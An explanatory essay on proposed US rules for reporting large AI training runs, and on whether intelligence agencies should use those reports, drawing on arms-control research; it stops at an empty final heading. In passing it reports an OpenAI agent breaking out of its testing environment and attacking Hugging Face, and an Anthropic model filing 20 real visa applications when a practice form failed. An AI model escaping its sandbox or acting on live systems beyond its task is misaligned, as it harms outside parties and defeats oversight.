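# Safety and intelligence uses of reports on large AI training runs

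## What training-run reports contain and who receives them

A training-run report is a notice to a government that somebody plans to train a large AI model, is training one, or has finished. A company outside the United States that owns too few chips to train such a model might contract to use an American cloud provider's machines. Under a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024, the provider would have 15 days to tell the department who the customer is, how it pays, how much computation the training will take, and when the work should begin and end. The department said it was worried that hostile actors might use American machines to build tools for cyberattacks. An intelligence agency would also learn about a foreign laboratory's plans from the same report, and people disagree about whether such agencies should have that information.

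A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. The largest runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP, or the size of a computing cluster, above which a report is due. Computation is a practical trigger for reporting because a provider can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. A cloud provider rents out computing power, a service that US rules call "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). A know-your-customer rule requires a company to verify and record its customers' identities, as banks already must.

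Officials can use a report for safety, intelligence or enforcement. Safety use includes finding out whether a dangerous model is on the way and arranging tests, as a testing body might. Intelligence use includes judging how far a foreign laboratory has come and deciding which accounts to watch. Enforcement use covers export controls, sanctions and penalties, as when a licensing officer checks the customer's name against a list of barred companies. A single field can serve all three uses. For example, a tester can use the estimated size of a run to predict how capable the model will be, and an analyst can use it to judge how ambitious the laboratory is.

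### Reports on foreign customers

The first US channel grew out of concern about foreign hacking. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), which does not mention AI, directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain a court order or similar legal process. Foreign resellers of American cloud capacity make the hackers even harder to trace.

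President Biden added AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2(c) directed the department to propose requiring cloud providers to report whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that might be able to help with cyberattacks (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). Until the department set a technical test, a model met that description if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and ran on a very large cluster in a single data centre.

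The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, put both orders into one draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider would have to report a covered transaction once it had "knowledge" of it. BIS took its definition of knowledge from its export regulations, which include awareness that something is highly probable and let officials infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider could therefore not avoid the duty by choosing not to ask what a customer was doing with its chips. The draft set no compute threshold. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could revise as the technology changed.

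AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the draft rule, whose reporting trigger covers any transaction by or for a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of such a model. In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and makes part of the investment in cloud credits. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the credits will go towards a large model. In another, a run starts below the threshold, but the duty to report begins when an adjustment partway through gives the provider reason to think that the finished model will cross it. If a provider trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment housed in somebody else's building, the provider must report, rather than the building's owner.

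The provider must file a report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which must pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. The provider has a new 15-day period to answer any further questions from the department or correct any errors it discovers. If a reseller fails to comply and does not correct the failure, the provider must stop supplying it. The definition of a US provider excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as several companies had requested when the department first consulted on the 2021 order.

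The draft's know-your-customer rules support its reporting rules. Providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from foreign customers, and identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a customer or substantially controls it. They would keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Each year, they would also describe to the department the tools they use to detect large training runs. A provider with a good programme against abuse could be exempted from the identity checks but would still have to report training runs.

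The draft takes its authority and penalties from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. A civil fine could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

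### Reports by developers and cluster owners

The second channel is domestic. Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to obtain reports from companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the government to question companies about American industry's capacity to support national defence.

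This channel went further than the first because BIS used it. On 26 January 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It later called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), the press release announcing a proposed ongoing reporting requirement.

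BIS published the standing version in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would cover American companies, and anybody located in the United States, if they carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also cover them if they acquire, develop or possess a cluster that can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. A cluster with a theoretical peak of exactly 10^20 operations a second would need about eleven and a half days at that speed to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their peak, so the run would take longer.

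The cluster test differs from the interim one in Biden's executive order, which set the networking speed at 100 gigabits a second and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS tripled the speed, which takes slower clusters out of the rule, and dropped the single-data-centre condition. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

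Companies would notify BIS by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would cover work already under way and plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS could then ask for clarification, which the company would have seven days to provide. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

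Few companies would have had to meet these requirements at the time. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that compliance would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

### The fields side by side

| Field | Provider's report on a foreign customer (January 2024 proposal) | Report by a US developer or cluster owner (September 2024 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
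| Identity | Legal name, address, country of incorporation, beneficial owners up to the ultimate one | The company reports on itself, and states who owns and who holds the model weights |
| Payment and contact | Card, account or virtual-wallet identifiers; email; telephone | Not on the list |
| Network traces | Internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access | Not on the list |
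| The run | Estimated number of operations; expected start and end dates | Training under way or planned within six months |
| Hardware | Model of the main AI chip | Clusters above the threshold; the executive order asks for their location and total computing power |
| Security | Rules for guarding model weights; thefts and insider incidents of the past four years | Physical and cyber protection of the training process and of the weights |
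| Danger tests | Not on the list | Results of red-team tests and the measures taken in response |
| Further questions | Any activity or risk that raises national-security concerns | The same, and also safety and reliability |

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Red-team tests are deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. Until official guidance was ready, the executive order gave priority to tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

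The first report identifies who is training the model but contains little about the model itself. Its payment identifiers and access logs come almost unchanged from the 2021 order. An investigator needs them to trace a hacker, but they do little to show whether a model can help make a pathogen. The provider does not have to state what the model is for, what data it learns from or how it performed in any test. A safety official would learn that a large run exists and whom to ask about it, but would have to ask follow-up questions to learn the rest. The first report would be more useful to an intelligence analyst because it names the laboratory and gives its owners, choice of chip and timetable.

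The draft does not make clear whether the security practices and past breaches in that report are the provider's or the customer's. A cloud company knows its own safeguards, but it may know little about a theft that its customer suffered three years ago on other machines. BIS's preamble also describes the reportable information more narrowly than the rule text does. It mentions only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run, while the rule text adds the operation count, the dates, the chip model and the security questions.

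The developer's report is much closer to what a testing body would want, since it contains test results and the fixes that followed them. It is also more sensitive, because it puts a company's unreleased plans, its defences and the known weaknesses of its models in one government file.

### Stated purposes and limits on later use

Neither proposal's main declared purpose was safety, in the sense of independent testing on behalf of the public. The January draft lists three aims: to keep records that help law enforcement, to stop foreign persons from using American cloud services for cyberattacks, and to safeguard national security. The third is broad enough to cover much intelligence work. In the accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule put "foreign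 malicious cyber actors on notice".

The September proposal was about the defence industry, as its statute required. BIS argued in the Federal Register that military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on the most capable models, so the government needed to know how many American companies were building them and whether it should stimulate development. BIS discussed safety mostly in terms of reliability, since a model that behaves unpredictably is of little use in a weapon, where an error can kill. It also raised a concern closer to the usual meaning of AI safety, that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use such models to develop weapons. BIS said the government had to know about dangerous capabilities in order to prepare.

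In the debate over separating safety and intelligence uses, critics who object that intelligence agencies would divert safety reports from their proper purpose have to account for drafts in which national security was the purpose from the start. But defenders can't infer from the word "security" that anyone had thought through which agencies would read the files.

Both proposals send the reports to the Commerce Department's BIS, which also administers export controls. Neither sends them to an intelligence agency or to the department's AI testing body, then called the US AI Safety Institute and since 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the department had to consult the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, among others, when it set the thresholds for domestic reports, when it exempted a cloud provider from identity checks, and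 when it considered barring a foreign customer from American cloud services.

The January text requires providers to keep customer records from outsiders and from employees who have no need to see them. It has no matching clause that limits how the department, or any agency with which it shares a report, may use that report. Trump's parent order goes further, stating that nothing in it restricts authorised intelligence, military or law-enforcement activities. That provision does not by itself entitle an intelligence agency to receive a report, but it makes it hard to read the order as preventing information given for one use from serving another.

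The September proposal includes the confidentiality clause of the Defense Production Act, which restricts publication and disclosure but does not list permitted uses. BIS also said that it conducts its industrial surveys at the request of offices in the Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, so the findings of such surveys are expected to be shared outside the bureau.

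### What is in force

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and AGORA now marks it as defunct. The revocation ended the instructions behind both reporting duties. It did not cover Trump's own 2021 order, which rests on an emergency that continued into the Congress that opened that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to that Congress, describes the cyber threat as continuing. An executive order therefore still supports the know-your-customer half of the January proposal, but the order that called for the half on training runs has been revoked.

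BIS based the survey powers in its September proposal on the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, an older order that delegated those powers to the Commerce Department. As long as Congress keeps the powers in force, BIS could in principle send out another survey without reviving Biden's order. Doing so would take a new decision, and the quarterly reporting duty would still need a final rule.

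No final rule has been found for either proposal. A third-party tracker of federal rulemaking lists none for the September draft, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), or for the January draft, which it lists as Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This is weak evidence, since such a tracker could miss a formal withdrawal, but a proposed rule is not binding whether or not it has been withdrawn.

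Cloud providers do face export controls. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips, and an American may need one to support a cloud service, if they know the result will be a model for military-intelligence or mass-destruction weapons purposes in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The guidance listed warning signs and checks that companies should make on customers and data centres. A provider that follows it will learn much of what the January proposal would have required it to find out, but the guidance does not require providers to report that information regularly to the government.

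Export controls developed around the shipment of goods and fit poorly when a customer abroad rents time on a chip that never moves. The Remote Access Security Act, which House members introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would add remote access to the export-control statute. It would govern permission to use the chips and would not require a report on each large run, but a licence application can reveal many of the same facts.

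Much of the dispute over intelligence use therefore concerns rules that the US government proposed but never finished. The federal government has compelled reports of this kind mainly through its survey of early 2024, which covered domestic developers. No American cloud provider has had to file the kind of report on a foreign customer described at the start, so there is no direct evidence of how customers, providers or agencies would behave under such a rule.

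## The case for letting security agencies use the reports

Supporters of intelligence use first argue that the safety and intelligence uses overlap. If a cloud provider reports that a foreign company has booked enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, anyone who reads the report learns both that a possibly dangerous model is coming and that a foreign company will own it. Redacting the intelligence would also remove the safety information.

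BIS came close to this reasoning in September 2024, when it raised concerns about adversaries and non-state groups that tied a model's danger partly to who holds it. A testing body can measure how well a model writes malware, but it can't learn from the model whether the customer works for a foreign military.

A second argument is that security agencies have the expertise to judge how urgent a test result is. If a test shows that a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, the urgency depends on which stations use the software, and on whether a hostile government already knows of the flaws or has been trying to break in. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret and show it only to staff with security clearances. In the United States, many of the cleared staff who work on cyber threats are at the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and code-making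 agency. Even De Mooy (2026), a critic of current US policy, accepts part of this argument. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls security review before a model's release reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

The NSA's expertise alone does not justify routinely sending it every report. The agency could lend an analyst to the testing body, or answer the testers' questions about a particular customer, without seeing all the reports. It needs the reports themselves only if its staff would notice something in them that the testers would not have known to ask about.

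Supporters think that a firewall, meaning a barrier between one use of information and another, would cause the government to miss threats. For example, a reseller might book computing capacity for a company with an unremarkable name, which an intelligence agency knows from an intercepted message is a purchasing front for a weapons laboratory. BIS has no reason to ask about the company. If a firewall keeps the report inside BIS, the agency doesn't learn about the booking from it, and neither office knows enough to act. Supporters can cite the old American barrier between intelligence officers and criminal investigators as a precedent.

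In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Because the companies were responsible for these delays, the episode is better evidence for prompt reporting than for passing reports between agencies.

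Sharing reports could also protect the company that files them. If an agency knows from a report when and where a large run will start, it can watch for attempts to steal the model's weights.

Finally, supporters argue that the government is entitled to information about foreign laboratories that rent American machines. Such a laboratory has chosen to work where US law applies, and it may be using chips that it could not lawfully import. Supporters see no reason why the government should know less about this kind of customer than a bank must know about a depositor. This is a good argument for collecting the information, but it doesn't settle who may read it. It also hardly applies to American developers working on their own machines.

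### The view in official documents

US administrations of both parties have treated AI safety and national security as connected. BIS based its two 2024 proposals on national security and the needs of the defence industry. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Its full title, as recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covers American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI. The memorandum applied mainly to government agencies, so it did not replace a reporting duty on companies. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treated foreign projects working on the most advanced models as a subject for intelligence collection.

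Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten US security or competitiveness. The instruction covers the "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines to include models, chips, data-centre storage and cloud services. A report that a foreign laboratory has rented an American cluster would fit that description closely. The Secretary of State must plan how to share the resulting analysis with allies.

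The same memorandum supports the argument about protection. Trump told the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the defence secretary), the Director of National Intelligence and others to form partnerships with willing firms to secure the companies' most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help vetting staff and better security at data centres. They also address "malicious distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers to copy its abilities.

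Trump has barred national security agencies from using American AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and required them to respect the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens. These limits cover how agencies use AI systems, but not how they use information about the companies that build them. Foreign customers get no separate assurance.

The memorandum does not mention training-run reports. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes both BIS and the government's AI testing body.

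### One testing body with two jobs

CAISI comes closest to a working example of shared use. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it made voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release for national-security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones. It also published evaluations of Chinese models. The same office could therefore warn an American company about a weakness and inform the government about a competitor, using much the same tests.

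CAISI's record suggests that the same staff can do both jobs. It is weaker evidence about confidential reports, because nobody had to trust CAISI with a foreign laboratory's unannounced plans. American developers provided their models by agreement, and testers can download openly released Chinese models.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an order that gave the NSA a formal role in judging new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the process in stages.

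Officials first build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure a model's skill at cyberattack and defence. The secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) lead this work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in biology.

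The officials then set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides after consulting several others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, which may itself come before the public release. The developer and the government can also choose together which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems first.

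Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The word "use" matters most for a firewall. It could limit the NSA to using a submitted model for the agreed assessment, or it could refer only to the use of intellectual property. Trump left the details to a framework that officials were to write within 60 days.

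The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it. De Mooy reports that, while officials were still writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI restricted the rollout of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A company that has watched this happen may not feel free to refuse, even though the arrangement is formally voluntary.

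Outsiders cannot check how the framework settles what the reports may be used for. The administration finished it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

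The argument from expertise doesn't require this much secrecy. De Mooy notes that the government has long published its export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could likewise publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

US officials have reportedly applied the security argument to access to new models. According to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic*, the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first. That is a coherent reason for a delay, though the delay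 keeps a model from one of the best-resourced government testers in the world.

### GOLD EAGLE

The order's clearest use of shared information for defence is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Advanced models can find weaknesses in software faster than its owners can repair them, so somebody has to decide which repairs come first. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form the clearinghouse, which would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and help distribute patches. Companies would take part voluntarily.

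The White House announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, and the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). In its announcement, the White House (2026) claimed a speed and scale "never seen before".

GOLD EAGLE fits the argument that information should reach those who can act on it. A bank that learns of a flaw can install a patch, whatever the source of the warning. The NSA's position is more complicated because it also breaks into foreign networks, and unrepaired flaws can help it do so. Information about a software flaw is also easier to share than a training-run report, because repairing the flaw benefits everyone who uses the software, while a report exposes one company's plans.

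### CAISI stops publishing

The week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was among the companies that defended CAISI.

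By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. It had no permanent head and was still not publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

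Some of the people quoted did not object to this, and argued that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. But the loss of publication weakens the case for shared use. CAISI's public assessments let outside researchers see what the government had found. If security agencies take over the testing and keep the results to themselves, the government may judge the risks better while everyone else knows less about them.

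### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of wider AI policy as head of the new Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its recommendations. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The report to Trump is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories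 to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Michael took charge of designing the reporting process. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including those that occur during training.

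Clayton has described his task in terms closer to policing than to espionage. In an interview reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he called for a "candid and comprehensive" exchange with companies to keep the government informed without holding back development. The practical case for shared use is that one official hears what companies know, compares it with secret intelligence and can press for a remedy. This arrangement also means that companies make their admissions to the person responsible for foreign intelligence.

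On 12 November the force's members discussed national standards for developers' incident reports and ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. At another meeting that autumn, companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, agreed to dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

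Prosecutors also have a link to the force. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and made it the main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Companies that report to the government may therefore want to know whether an intelligence-led body can pass their information to an enforcement body.

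### Why none of this restores training-run reports

The 2026 measures deal with finished or nearly finished models and with things that have gone wrong, while the 2024 proposals dealt with computation, often before a model existed.

| | Training-run reports proposed in 2024 | Model access under Executive Order 14409 | Incident reports planned by the Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large training run or computing cluster | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | A breach, hack, bypassed safeguard or similar event |
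| Who comes forward | Cloud providers for foreign customers; US developers and cluster owners | Developers that choose to take part | AI developers |
| Timing | Within 15 days of a cloud transaction; quarterly for US companies, with plans six months ahead | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Immediately after the incident, by the force's demand |
| What the government receives | Who is training, how large the run is and when it takes place | Access to the model | An account of what happened and the response |
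| Legal force | Binding, had BIS issued final rules | Voluntary | Under consideration |
| Leading office | BIS | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Michael's office is designing the process |

An American developer may reveal a training run by asking early whether its model qualifies, but the government learns of the run only if the developer asks. None of these measures requires a foreign laboratory using rented American chips to come forward, and none involves the cloud provider that could identify it.

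The force could still ask for more. Clayton's group is concentrating on existing law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). That law includes BIS's power to survey American developers, if Congress keeps that power in force. But another survey would not supply the reports on foreign customers, which the Director of National Intelligence would have most reason to read.

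## The case against: keep the uses apart, or do not collect

Critics of intelligence use agree that it does harm but disagree about the remedy. Some would have governments collect training-run reports but bar their use for intelligence. Others would collect much less, or nothing, because nobody can misuse or steal a report that was never filed. A foreign laboratory that expects American agencies to use a report against it has a reason to avoid American clouds or disguise its runs. If it does, safety officials lose their warning too.

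The argument for keeping safety and intelligence uses apart comes mostly from research on arms control, where governments have long faced a similar problem. Most arguments for collecting less come from comments that American organisations sent to BIS in 2024.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own government in a war. They use this to explain why countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arming is very expensive for all of them. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

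Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to be sure it doesn't. In each round, the first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If the investment fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance that cheating is discovered is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises that chance from 0.55 to 0.91.

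In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible only if the level of monitoring, τ, is high enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) and low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces (the security requirement). If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows, the two states go without a deal that would have benefited both. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the states in the model would always reach a deal.

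The monitoring state may sincerely promise not to exploit what its inspectors see, but the other state cannot hold it to that promise later. How much this matters depends on which other secrets are near what is being inspected. The problem is greater at a missile base, which has many military secrets around it, than at a civilian reactor, which has few.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals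 as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That claim can't be tested, but the case does show that refusing an inspection is poor evidence of guilt when the inspected party has good reason to fear spies.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, American officials proposed access to a single production plant and devised a sensor for its exit. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some violations might go unseen.

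Unlike the sensor, which never gathered the secret, a firewall lets an office gather it and then limits how it may be used. The inspected party must therefore trust whoever runs the firewall. Coe and Vaynman see the same weakness in neutral third-party monitors, because a state may suspect that its adversary has infiltrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the one in Iraq.

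### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson ask when governments that have evidence about whether someone has broken an international rule will share it. Sharing can bring what they call incrimination benefits, the political gains from exposing a violator or clearing oneself. It can also bring adaptation costs, which arise when others use the information to change their behaviour in harmful ways. A disclosure dilemma arises when both are substantial.

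Spy agencies usually fear that disclosure will reveal their sources and methods. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they withheld it.

Companies' secrets create the same dilemma. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give details of its shipbuilders' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was hiding illegal subsidies or protecting ordinary business secrets. Safety officials could face the same doubt about a laboratory that declines to describe its training run.

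According to Carnegie and Carson, removing the sensitive details often fails because investigators need those details and have little reason to trust a summary from an interested party. They argue that an international body should act as a "bank vault" that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it, and publishes only its conclusions. Its security need not be perfect, because a government will share evidence once the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The protection was still useful because it kept everyone else out.

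That is less reassuring for a foreign laboratory that reports to Washington. The laboratory's main worry may be American intelligence, and the American government would own the vault. A system that keeps out everyone except the most capable spy agencies would not keep out American ones.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), an article that grew out of the book's nuclear chapter, tests the theory on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to one summary of its findings, member states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

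This evidence concerns intelligence flowing into a verification body, so it does not support cutting BIS or a testing body off from the spy agencies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise regards such sharing as risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control agreements. An intelligence agency that knows of a front company could give BIS the name, and BIS could check it against the reports without handing them over. This would catch the disguised customer in the supporters' example, if the agency trusted BIS with the name. A firewall that lets tips in but keeps reports from going out is therefore consistent with both bodies of research.

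### Applying the theory to training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set size. Laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and could ask for access if it suspected a breach. The agreement would leave both countries free to build what they liked and only reduce the chance of surprise.

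A large training run should be easy to monitor in some respects, because its chips, power supply and cooling are hard to hide. But the same cluster may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone who checks the size of one run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for secret work.

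Even a very short report can reveal more than its author intended. Daley notes that a series of bare totals may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, while chip outages may show how reliable a country's machines are. An analyst can combine this information with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The reporting party also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from stored data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that in arms control generally, technology that improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage.

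Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A party that fears espionage restricts what it reports, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its critics abroad use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

Daley proposes a design requirement he calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Independent experts would test how much information leaks through repeated queries or in combination with other data. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. It also could not restrict what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

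Other writers on AI agreements have taken up the same trade-off:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. Monitors would then have fewer unrelated secrets around them, which is the condition under which Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest.
- *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews earlier security agreements and concludes that AI agreements must balance transparency against privacy. It cites the rejection of a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty, where concern about proprietary information played a part.
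- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to check large-scale AI development that protect company secrets, state secrets and personal data together.

These proposals all concern agreements between states. In Daley's example, each side gives up some secrecy and in return gets warning of the other's plans. Under BIS's cloud proposal, a foreign laboratory would have received only continued access to American machines, so it would have had less reason to tolerate the risk.

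### An illustration with numbers

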